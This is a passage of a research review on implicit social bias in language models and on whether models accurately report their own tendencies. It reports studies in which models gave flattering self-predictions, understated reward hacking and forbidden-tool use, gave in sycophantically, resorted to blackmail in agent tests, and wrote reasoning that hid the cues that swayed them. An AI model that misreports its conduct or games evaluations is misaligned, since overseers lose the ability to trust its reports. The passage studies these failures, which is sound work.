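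The version for models uses no reaction times. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and asks the model to write one of the labels after each word. Half of the words fit the stereotype of one group (home, wedding) and half fit the stereotype of the other (office, salary). The score is

N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

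Here a and b are the labels, A and B are the sets of words that stereotypes link to a and b respectively, and N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model gave to a. A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, −1 means that every pairing reverses it, and 0 means no association.

In one example, GPT-4 had to label 16 words "white" or "black". It labelled all eight positive words, including "joyful" and "lovely", "white", and all eight negative words, including "agony" and "nasty", "black". The score is 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. A model that chose between the two labels at random, with equal probability, would produce this list about once in 65,000 attempts. When GPT-4 paired school subjects with "boy" and "girl", it paired five of the seven sciences with "boy" and five of the seven humanities with "girl", which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

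It helps to check the denominators before comparing scores between studies. Suppose a model gives Julia three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words. Julia then has four words in total and Ben has ten, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. Bai and colleagues report 0.29 for this case because their example divides both counts by seven, the number of words of each type.

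Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The main evaluation ended in May 2024, so these models are now dated. The test covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant associations for 19 of them. The two exceptions were names of Asian and Hispanic origin. The associations were strongest for race, and larger models tended to score higher.

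In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) report significant bias in the direction a stereotype would predict for 15 of the 21 topics. For sexual orientation, however, the models leaned towards positive words for gay people.

### From words to decisions

Bai and colleagues then wrote a decision task for each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running one workshop on weddings and one on management, then recommends who should lead which. In another, a Black child and a White child enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". A decision scores 1 if it disadvantages the marginalised group and 0 if it does the reverse, so an unbiased model would average 0.5.

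The models' decisions were significantly biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The exceptions this time were Buddhism and body weight. GPT-4 tended to recommend White candidates for an executive job and Black candidates for a secretarial one. The bias was weaker than in the word test. If each prompt produced a single decision, the published t-statistic implies that about 61% of decisions went against the marginalised group. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-test prompts.

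When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, it missed most of it.

### Does the word test measure more than knowledge?

People who reject a stereotype still know what it is, and could use that knowledge to complete a word list. The instructions require a label for every word and do not offer "neither". The stereotype may be the only clue to the expected answer, since nothing else distinguishes Julia from Ben. On this view, the test shows that a model has learned a stereotype, but not whether the stereotype would affect its decisions.

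*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post about the preprint of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai et al., 2024), points out that some of these associations carry information. For example, more men than women used to have jobs outside the home in many countries, and a model needs to represent that history. Bai and colleagues partly agree. They say that a model with no such associations might be unable to detect stereotypes, and they recommend the word test as a first sign of a problem. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about the original test. According to Apsel and Jones, some treat its results as unconscious personal attitudes, while others treat them as a record of which things a person has often encountered together.

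"White" and "black" also name colours, which have their own positive and negative meanings. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the models associated negative words less strongly with African names than with the word "black". GPT-4's perfect score may therefore partly reflect the colours' meanings.

The decision task is the main evidence against the objection. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word list and then make the matching decision in the same prompt. GPT-4 tended to make more biased decisions after lists with higher scores. In their logistic regression, a one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68 (a coefficient of 0.986). If GPT-4 made the biased decision half the time after a list that scored 0, it would make it about 73% of the time after a list that scored 1.

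This is only a partial answer. GPT-4 could see its own word list when it decided, so it may have just been staying consistent with what it had written. The decision also repeats much of the word test, because a model that has just given "wedding" to Julia is then asked who should run the wedding workshop. The model itself wrote the profiles that are supposed to inform its choice.

Models can also turn a slight lean into a fixed answer, as GPT-4o did in Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test. A model that always sends Julia to the wedding workshop may therefore associate women with weddings only weakly, but its users would still get the same biased recommendation.

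Bai and colleagues also showed GPT-4 one profile at a time, with no comparison, and asked for a yes or no. It approved favourable assignments for marginalised groups 97% of the time and for other groups 93% of the time. For unfavourable assignments, the figures were 85% and 59%. GPT-4 tended to assign men to science in the paired task, but it usually accepted women for science when it considered them alone, saying yes 91% of the time.

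The decision task shows that the associations extend beyond word lists to recommendations, but not that they would outweigh relevant information about a person. A stronger test would keep that information the same, change only the cue to the person's group, and leave out the stereotyped words.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, came closer to this by never mentioning race. They gave models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the writers. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". In one version of the experiment, the paired texts had the same meaning and differed only in dialect.

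The study covered 12 models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. Hofmann and colleagues looked at which adjectives the models associated with each dialect, and compared them with the adjectives that Americans had associated with African Americans in surveys since 1933. The models' associations were closest to those in the 1933 survey, and on average even less favourable. When asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more positive answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it only used the dialect.

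The models were also less likely to match speakers of African American English with any of 84 occupations. The jobs they associated least with the dialect, such as professor and economist, require a degree, while those they associated most with it included cook, guard and singer. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

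The adjective and occupation results could still reflect only knowledge, since a model could be predicting how other people would describe a speaker, or who holds which jobs. The death penalty result is harder to explain this way. How a defendant speaks has no bearing on the right punishment, so knowing the stereotype gives a model no reason to change its decision. However, the case was invented, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat a full court record.

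A general bias against non-standard English does not explain the results well either. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and concluded that neither a bias against dialects in general nor one against errors could account for the stereotypes.

### Does training change only what models say?

Hofmann and colleagues argue that training on human feedback hides racism without removing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tested a similar idea on several stereotypes. To measure implicit bias, they gave a model a sentence with two blanks, one linked to each side of a stereotype, and ten words to choose from, five for each group. They counted a response as stereotyped only if both blanks matched the stereotype. To measure explicit bias, they completed the sentence with the stereotype and asked the model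 how much it agreed.

Zhao and colleagues call the second step "self-reflection", but the models were judging a general statement without seeing their earlier choices. A model that disagreed with the statement was therefore not denying anything about its own behaviour.

The table gives the share of stereotyped responses in three of the six areas tested, with the implicit score first and the explicit score second.

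| Model | Gender and career or family | Gender and occupation | Race and emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.94 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89 / 0.21 | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.78 / 0.38 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.97 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.20 | 0.27 / 0.00 |
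| Llama 2 70B | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.00 |

The implicit scores should be compared with what an unbiased model would score. A model that picked two of the ten words at random would match the stereotype 5/10 × 5/9 = 28% of the time. If it always took one word from each group but ignored the stereotype, it would match 50% of the time. Most of the gender scores are far above both figures, but the race scores all lie between about 27% and 46%. The race scores are therefore not good evidence of racial bias, even though Zhao and colleagues describe the implicit stereotypes as strong in general.

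The models did not always reject stereotypes when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with more than half of the statements about occupations. The researchers chose occupations that mostly men or mostly women do, according to US employment figures, so a model might agree with a statement because it seemed accurate.

Zhao and colleagues preference-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models on examples of harmless answers. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed roughly the same. The largest Llama model fits this pattern less well. Its base version scored only 0.03 for explicit bias, while the tuned version's six explicit scores average 0.21. The base version may have scored low because it was worse at following the instructions for rating a statement. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment increases implicit bias by making models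 less aware of race.

Jessica argues that the gap exists because fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompts used in fine-tuning. A prompt unlike those, such as a word list, may still reveal associations the model learned in pretraining.

### Reasoning helps some models on some stereotypes

Newer models often write out reasoning before they answer, which might let them detect a stereotype. Apsel and Jones repeated the word test with and without reasoning, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown bias in the expected direction. They ran each test 50 times and averaged the scores.

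| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut Claude's score by about 70%, but the small change for Gemini was not significant and Llama's score did not change. The GPT comparison is less direct because GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones prompted it to think step by step.

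Across the models, reasoning reduced bias most for the association between race and guilt, then for the one between gender and career. It made almost no difference for skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because words such as "dark" and "thin" have common meanings unrelated to people, whereas the stereotype about race and guilt is obvious.

Apsel and Jones then tested associations with no social content. "Restore" and "cause" are both neutral words, but people usually write about restoring good things and causing bad ones. The models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this. So reasoning does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. They think it may instead bring in values that developers emphasised during training.

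A model could also recognise the word test as a test of stereotypes and balance its list on purpose. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the models' written reasoning, which might have shown whether this happened. They caution that the models may simply have scored lower on this test. They also did not repeat the decision task, so it is unknown whether the same reasoning would make Claude or o3 less biased when choosing between job candidates.

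### A hiring bias that favours women

Jessica recommends judging evidence of bias partly by how likely the task is to occur in practice, and gives ranking job applicants as an example. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for each of 700 job descriptions across 70 professions. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each model then saw the same CVs in a fresh context with the names' genders swapped, so the male and female candidates were equally qualified overall.

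The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and the preference for women was significant in all 22 models. From Bai and colleagues' results, we might have expected them to favour men, at least for senior or technical jobs. The preference for women grew when the CVs also stated the candidates' gender. The models explained at length which candidate was better qualified, although differences between the CVs could not have produced the overall preference.

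When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for men and "Candidate B" for women, several models slightly preferred Candidate A. This preference was for the label, since the models chose men and women equally often once each label was used equally for both.

The bias almost disappeared when the models rated CVs one at a time. Rozado reports average ratings of 8.65 out of 10 for women and 8.61 for men. Bai and colleagues had also found less bias when models did not compare candidates, though in their study the bias was usually against women. A difference of 0.04 points would rarely matter between two very different candidates, but it could decide a near-tie. Each of Rozado's pairs contained two CVs for the same profession, so they may often have been close in quality. The experiment does not show how often the models would choose a CV with a woman's name over a clearly better one with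 a man's name.

Most of the models also favoured whichever candidate the prompt listed first. Kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*, a newsletter from a company that sells CV tools, gives the figure as 63.5%. If that is right, order mattered more than gender. In log-odds, the preference for women is ln(0.569/0.431) = 0.28 and the preference for first place is ln(0.635/0.365) = 0.55. Suppose the two effects add together and are the same for every pair:

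Woman first: 0.28 + 0.55 = 0.83, so she wins about 70% of the time

Woman second: 0.28 − 0.55 = −0.27, so she wins about 43% of the time

If a company always listed men first, the model would therefore seem to prefer men. In a follow-up report, Rozado (2026) again found that most models favoured the first candidate when being chosen was an advantage. He also found a small effect of ethnicity, which disappeared when the prompt no longer stated the candidates' ethnicity.

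Other hiring studies disagree about the direction of the gender bias. *JobFair* found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in healthcare. But The Register (2025) reported that mid-sized open-weight models tended to favour men when asked to choose between an equally qualified man and woman in a study of 332,044 job ads from India.

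## What do models say when asked about their own tendencies?

Researchers who studied stereotypes mostly asked models for opinions about social groups, not for predictions of how often their own decisions would favour one group. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Some covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy (giving in to users who are wrong), reward hacking (choosing wrong answers to earn points) and lying under pressure. The rest tested models acting as agents with tools, for example whether they broke an airline's rules or resorted to blackmail. The study included nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which made 12 entries in total.

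These evaluations mostly concern conduct, apart from those on factual knowledge. None of them measures favourite words, random numbers, story names or option order, so the results apply to those habits only by analogy.

### Asking a model for its own rates

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answered multiple-choice questions and a user then insisted that a different option was right. For each school subject, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They also described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

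The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero because it predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not identify the subjects where it gives in more often.

Averaged over all models and evaluations, plain self-reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with the measured rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, the average rose to 0.24. In a single evaluation, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that the predictions account for about 6% of the variation in those rates (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

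Noise in the measured rates does not explain these low scores. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given that noise, and the predictions based on exact questions typically reached about 27% of it. In the agent evaluations, however, the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so the low scores there may be partly due to the difficulty of forecasting the rest.

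### Is the model describing itself?

Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's behaviour with its answers about itself and with its answers about "capable AI agents in general", to rule out general knowledge about AI assistants.

| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Demographic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.15 |
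| Model asked about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.31 |

With the exact questions, asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is not statistically significant.

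The score of 0.35 for other models' predictions is less informative than it seems, because an average of several predictions is usually more accurate than any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by checking each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so they were barely more accurate for the model that made them.

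The scenarios addressed the model as "you", so a model might have been thinking of itself even when the question was about AI agents in general. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the surrounding text in the third person. The scores were again almost equal, at 0.37 for questions about the model and 0.38 for questions about AI agents in general. (These figures come from the data they used to develop the method, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

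Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, plain self-reports from frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from smaller ones, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Predicting demographic bias

Of the nine evaluations, the demographic one is the most similar to the hiring and stereotype experiments. It contains yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more or less often a model answered yes for people from various groups than for a 40-year-old white man, and had the model predict these gaps.

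Plain self-reports scored −0.11, so they did not indicate which gaps were larger. When given the exact questions, the model scored 0.26 whether it predicted its own gaps or those of AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about three quarters of the reliable variation in these gaps was not shared across models, so the models had plenty of individual behaviour to report. Predictions made from the exact questions contained a little information that the average behaviour of other models did not (a partial correlation of 0.15). This could come from slight self-knowledge or from a careful reading of the questions. Results for five of the 12 entries were too noisy to use, so the demographic figures come from seven entries from five models.

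### A flattering shift

In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower with the exact questions. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

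The models' flattering predictions about themselves were sometimes more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. For reward hacking, their predictions about themselves were on average only 2 points too low, while those about agents in general were 31 points too high. But in PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will use a forbidden tool, their predictions about themselves were 42 points too low.

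The models may also have understood the two questions differently. In a follow-up test, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. Models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked about "you", and to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. The invented model's claim that every number is equally likely could similarly be a policy rather than an estimate of how often it picks each number.

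Describing the misconduct more plainly lowered some models' predictions that they would engage in it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to zero when the description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

### Does a model's own record help?

Blandfort and Pawar also showed each model its measured rates in some situations and asked it to predict its rates in the rest. This raised the correlation to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, was given the same records and reached 0.28.

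Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be a better forecaster than many of the models it competed with. In a fairer test, six models each read the records of all six. The records were useful, but no more so to the model they described than to the others. Predictions scored 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's.

Another approach is to train a model on its record. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models for the tendency to say yes, which resembles a statistical habit more than anything in the nine evaluations does. They asked each model whether it had some trait, wording the questions so that admitting to the trait sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The gap between the two rates of admission measures yes-saying, and is 1 for a model that always says yes and 0 for one that answers only by content.

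The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured gaps. Because fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, the predictions made afterwards have two scores.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, compared with new behaviour | After, compared with old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
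| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

A fine-tuned model can describe how it behaved before fine-tuning rather than how it behaves now. Blandfort and Pawar say this partly happened to Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but the figures support the claim better for Qwen. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour, while Llama's were closer to its new behaviour.

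Gemma and Qwen scored 0.76 before any fine-tuning, far above the scores in the main study. General knowledge about AI assistants probably doesn't explain this, because the gaps were barely correlated between models. But the prompts included example questions, so the models may have based their predictions on how they would answer those examples. The result still suggests that models may predict a simple answering habit more easily than their conduct.

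What the models learned did not spread far. Gemma's plain self-reports on demographic decisions improved from 0.00 to 0.41, partly because fine-tuning made its decisions more like those of other models and so easier to predict. Across the four models, there was no consistent improvement for sycophancy or factual knowledge. (Training a model into a new behaviour and asking it to describe the change is a different experiment, with more encouraging results.)

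### Predicting the next few words

In 2024, Binder and colleagues made a stronger claim for self-knowledge in *Looking Inward*. According to Blandfort and Pawar, Binder's team fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses and took the models' success as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider could not get just by observing its behaviour.

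Blandfort and Pawar reproduced the improvement but dispute what it shows. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 examples of such properties, including the second word of its response. Before training, its accuracy was 45.8%, barely above the 43.2% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer. Training raised it to 73.6%, but the model's plain self-reports about conduct barely changed, going from 0.18 to 0.19. They conclude that predicting a response to one prompt and knowing one's behaviour across many situations are separate abilities.

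They also consider their own control stronger than an imitator, a second model trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. Because those examples are limited, the imitator could do worse than the original model even if the original had no special access to itself.

Naphade and colleagues nevertheless report evidence of privileged access in models without this special training. In one of their four tasks, a model had to predict which word would appear at a given position, from first to tenth, in the answer it would write. Llama 3.3 70B was right 60.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 42.6%. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

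Blandfort and Pawar's data suggests how both results could be true. They asked models to predict how a different, named model would do on factual questions. The predictions fitted the predictor's own results (0.28) better than those of the named model (0.21). Reading a question may lead a model towards its own answer, whichever model the prediction is about. This would help it predict its own words without giving it any knowledge of its usual behaviour. The evidence is tentative, though, because a related advantage in the same data almost disappeared in the final test.

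In another task, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But asking for a prediction may have made the model consider the dilemma more broadly, so that the prediction was partly a more careful answer to the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues found signs of this broader consideration in the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B.

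A model that can predict one of its answers may still be unable to report its habit. The invented model that gives 7 in 80 of 100 chats could predict its next random number correctly 80% of the time by answering 7, as it usually does. To report the habit, it would also have to state correctly that it gives 7 about 80 times in 100, rather than 10 times.

### A questionnaire for 25 models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with their habits of style and conduct. Earlier researchers had mostly given models personality tests designed for people. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

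A statistical analysis of the answers identified five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same traits. Contreras could then check, for example, whether the models that described themselves as more guarded also seemed more guarded to the raters.

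The models' self-reports generally did not match human ratings. The average correlation between the two was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by LLM judges, so they were not just noise. The self-reports were very consistent from one run to the next, so repeating the questionnaire would not have exposed the mismatch.

The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, where the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it well above.

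Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its interval includes zero. Contreras also compared self-reported verbosity with counts from the responses, which is the closest available check on a stylistic habit.

| Count | Correlation with self-reported verbosity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | 0.12 | −0.23 to 0.47 |
| Disclaimers | 0.26 | −0.41 to 0.61 |
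| Offers of further help | 0.35 | 0.01 to 0.64 |

The low correlation for words is not very surprising, because the verbosity items are mainly about disclaimers, introductions and offers. The correlation for disclaimers is a fairer test, but with only 25 models its interval is too wide to tell whether the self-reports are useful.

The format of the questionnaire also affected the results. Contreras measured the same behaviours with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (average correlation −0.07).

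A developer who checks self-reports only against LLM judges' ratings could overestimate how accurate the self-reports are. For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### Recognising a style on the page

Models can describe a lab's habits much better when they have an example to read. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five models one text at a time from a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, and asked which model had written it and why. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

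Desai and colleagues then combined the explanations into a profile of each lab's style. According to these profiles, GPT models write aphorisms, hedge their claims and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models put spaces around dashes and give the people they quote polished lines. Gemini models mix curly and straight quotation marks and reuse the same common names for invented people.

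Some of these descriptions are of text written by models from the describing model's own lab. Gemini 4 Argon identified the stock names in stories by Google's models, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the spaced dashes in news articles by Anthropic's models.

The models recognised these habits in texts they were shown, but did not report them unprompted. Each explanation concerned only one text. Desai and colleagues found the patterns across texts by keeping only features that a model mentioned often for one lab and much less often for the others. A model might identify the stock names in a story but still deny using them when it has no story to look at.

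Recognising a lab is also easier than recognising a particular model. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026. It attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, perhaps because K3 had learned from Claude's outputs. Blandfort and Pawar cite two studies in which models recognised their own writing better than chance, but the ten models in *Know Thyself?* rarely did.

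### Has anyone asked about favourite words and numbers?

One could test this directly by asking a model for its favourite words, names, numbers or positions and comparing its answers with counts from its output. A brief search found no such study for words, names or numbers; the search did not cover positions. The claim that models deny these habits therefore rests on isolated examples and on the results for conduct. It may be true, but nobody seems to have measured how often models deny them.

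One example is Phi-4's note that its number would differ each time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) quotes another, from a model's reasoning about how to pick a random digit, which includes the plan to "call my internal pseudo-random number generator". Language models do not normally contain one, because the software that picks each token makes the random draw. The statement misdescribes how the model will choose, but it does not directly deny favouring a digit, and one quotation cannot show how common such statements are.

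Parikh has extended the census of one-word answers to 105 models and 96 prompts, with up to eight answers per prompt from each model. Researchers could use these counts to test models' self-knowledge directly. "Serendipity" is still the most common answer to "pick a word", at 46%, but it would make a poor test because so many models share it.

An unusual favourite would work better. When asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times. The usual answer among the models is "cheddar". A researcher could ask Fable 5 how often it would name each cheese in 100 fresh chats, and then how often AI models in general would. If it predicted mostly gouda for itself and mostly cheddar for the others, general knowledge about AI models would not explain the difference. If it predicted cheddar for both, it would be describing AI models in general. If it predicted gouda for both, it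 might be giving its own answer regardless of which model the question was about.

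## Do a model's stated reasons mention the habit that swayed it?

A model that cannot predict how often it will give a particular answer might still give an accurate reason for a single decision. Researchers check this by changing one feature of a prompt to see whether the decision changes. If it does, they look for that feature in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer or in the explanation it gave afterwards.

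Suppose a model is given the same loan application twice, with only the applicant's religion changed. It approves one and rejects the other, and both times it gives only the applicant's debts as the reason. If, across many such pairs, the decision changes in favour of one religion more often than chance would explain, and the model rarely cites religion, then religion is an unverbalized factor.

### Hints planted in the prompt

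Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one condition, they showed a model several solved multiple-choice questions before the real one, with the options arranged so that the answer to every example was (A). Models such as GPT-3.5 then chose (A) more often on the real question, even when it was wrong. Their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for (A) based on the content of the question.

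This resembles position bias, but Turpin and colleagues put the pattern in the prompt, where the model could have found it by rereading the examples. If a model learned to prefer (A) in training, nothing in the prompt shows that preference, so it may be even harder to report.

Newer models that write long reasoning do better on such tests. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added several kinds of cue to MMLU questions and kept the cases where a model switched to the answer the cue suggested. An LLM judge passed a response only if its reasoning described the cue's effect, rather than just repeating the cue. The table shows how often three reasoning models passed.

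| Cue | Qwen (QwQ) | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours an answer | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for an answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square marks the right answer in each example | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| The prompt attributes an answer to the model | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The black square is the cue most like Turpin and colleagues' pattern, and even the best model reported the square's effect only about a third of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model reported that the question had changed its answer.

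The cue may not have caused some of these switches, because models also changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) corrects for these random changes, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 0.00 to 0.04 for acknowledging cues.

Chua and Evans suspect that preference tuning discourages models from mentioning cues. A reward model cannot detect that a cue changed the answer, and may score a confident argument above an admission of doubt. When they had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the reward models that developers used.

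### Searching for factors that nobody planted

Recent models often ignore planted hints, so researchers have few switched answers to study. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead built an automated search for ordinary features that affect models' decisions.

The search starts with a large set of cases, such as loan applications. Software sorts them into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases and proposes features that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It does not see any decisions, so they cannot influence its proposals.

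For each feature, a language model writes two versions of a case, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it. An LLM judge discards features whose two versions also differ in other ways, which were 42% of the candidates. The search also drops any feature that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original cases.

The tested model then decides on both versions of each case. If a feature has no effect, changed decisions should favour each version about equally often, so Arcuschin and colleagues test whether they favour one version significantly more often. They start with 20 cases per group and double the number at each stage, dropping features that are unlikely to reach significance. They set a stricter threshold when they test more features, because some would otherwise pass by chance. Finally, they discard any feature that the model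 cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

They ran the search on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3.

| Task | Cases | Unverbalized factors that improved an applicant's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing job candidates | 1,336 | Being a woman (5 models), a Black-sounding name (5), speaking Spanish (1) |
| Approving loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (5), good English (3), formal writing (2), minority ethnicity (2), minority religion (1) |
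| Admitting students | 1,500 | Minority ethnicity (4), being a woman (3) |

Each factor changed the acceptance rate by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The preference for women matches Rozado's hiring results, though all the candidates here applied for the same software engineering job.

To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow a bias and either hide or state it. The search found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly discarded all the stated ones.

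### How often is there an influence to mention?

The 30% threshold is not straightforward to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

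A difference of 3.7 points across 2,500 applications is about 93 extra approvals. The published p-value implies that the decision changed in about 350 applications, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance changes favour each side equally, about 260 of the 350 were due to chance, so Claude had no influence of religion to report in those cases. Claude cited religion in about 43 of the 350. If all 43 were among the 93 cases where religion did matter, it cited religion in nearly half of them. The bias is therefore well established, but the evidence that Claude rarely mentions it is weaker.

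The search also counts a feature as cited if the model says it does *not* matter. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. The search would discard that feature even if it had affected the decision, so its results leave out false denials.

Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no comparable reasoning training. Their search discarded almost the same share of features for the two models (97.0% and 97.2%) and found the same number of unverbalized biases in each. Reasoning training may therefore make a model more likely to mention a conspicuous hint without making it more likely to mention a minor detail of an application.

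### Promising an honest estimate

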